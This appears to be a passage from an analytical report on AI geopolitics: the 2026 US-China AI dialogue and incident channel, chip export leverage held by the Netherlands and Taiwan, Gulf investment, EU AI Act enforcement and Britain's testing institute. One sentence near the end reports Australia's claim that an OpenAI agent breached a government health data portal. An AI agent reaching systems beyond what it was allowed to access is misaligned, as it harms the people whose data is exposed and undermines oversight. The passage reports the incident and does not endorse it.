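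There is some evidence of the early steps. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Lu about a meeting in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan, with its opening line about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is only one remark, but American chip controls have had a more visible effect. They have given China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which Americans can then cite as proof of China's ambitions.

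Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because believing in it could start a real race. But if Beijing decided tomorrow to race for superintelligence, it would still be short of advanced chips. The race would therefore develop slowly, and the US and Chinese governments would have time to change course.

### The US-China dialogue

The two governments have begun to discuss the danger directly. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first session in the United States in September. The session was part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

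Later that month, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government refers to "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Beijing said it "respects the US side's wording". The difference is only in vocabulary, and the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not a negotiation over who may build superintelligence.

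Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not be able to launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Xi did call for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

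The incident channel is also unfinished. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two countries agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other of incidents, but that what it would cover and how it would work are still unclear. UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next session, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

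In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Chan suggests an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital as an example. The US federal government still relies on labs to report such incidents voluntarily, so the channel would depend on what American companies chose to report.

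The dialogue does not limit how either country develops AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" during his visit. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might be near the most the relationship would allow. He added that China is close enough behind the United States to think it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. The talks could still reduce the chance that one government mistakes an accident for an attack.

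### Chipmakers, funders and regulators

Other governments control things that both American and Chinese labs need. The Netherlands and Taiwan have the most leverage because they are hardest to replace.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. In 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that export controls were for his country to decide. He also opposed an American bill to tighten restrictions on chipmaking equipment, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. But the Dutch government doesn't have full control over ASML's exports, because the machines contain American parts, which gives the United States legal power over where they go.

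Taiwan can affect the race because its largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. In 2025 Taiwan began to require licences for exports to Huawei and to China's leading chipmaker, SMIC. It could in theory cut off American companies as well, but it depends on the United States for weapons, and China claims the island as its territory. The two larger powers also bargain over Taiwan. Xi raised it with Trump in Shenzhen, and Trump said that the United States did not support its independence, according to Global Times.

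Cutting off new chips or chipmaking machines works slowly, because the ones already installed keep working. If a lab's computing power normally grows four- to fivefold a year, then a month after losing its supply it would have 11 to 13% less than it had expected. After a year, it would have only a fifth to a quarter of what it had expected. A Dutch or Taiwanese embargo could therefore decide a race that lasted years, but it would hardly affect an intelligence explosion that was over in weeks.

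The Gulf states offer money and electricity. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of the first investors in Stargate, and the United Arab Emirates is building a data-centre campus planned to use five gigawatts. Labs that need outside capital have reason to listen to these states, but Google and Microsoft can pay for much of their own expansion. The Gulf states, like some other countries, also need American permission to import the best chips. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the November rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. A country that hosts data centres gains jobs and influence, but Washington can still decide which chips go into them.

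The European Union's power comes from its market of about 450 million people. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents, test a model, order its developer to reduce risks, and restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission has more formal authority over frontier models than any American federal agency, but this authority applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. A lab that kept its best system for its own research could largely avoid it, and a company could also choose not to sell in Europe rather than comply.

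Britain has expertise instead of a large market. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, often before release, but the labs take part voluntarily and the institute cannot stop them from releasing a model. It can still give ministers and allies an early warning. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its American parent company controls the data centres.

### Two governments or many

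Only the American and Chinese governments could order most of the leading labs to stop work or hand over their models. If being a central player means deciding who builds the most capable AI and what it is used for, at most two states could be central players, and neither was making those decisions in 2026. They were competing over chips, markets and military uses while their companies pursued AGI.

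The Netherlands and Taiwan can influence who is able to compete, and the EU can set conditions for selling the results. These powers make them important in a slow race, but in a fast one they would probably have to accept decisions made in Washington, Beijing or a lab. Other countries would still bear some of the consequences. VOA reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there. The planned incident channel would connect only the United States and China.

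Smaller states have most to gain by bargaining early, because they would have much less to offer once a lab had all the chips it needed to start an intelligence explosion. The Netherlands, for example, could make its cooperation on export controls conditional on a say in how the United States tests and uses its most powerful systems. It would get a better deal if Taiwan and the EU made the same demand.
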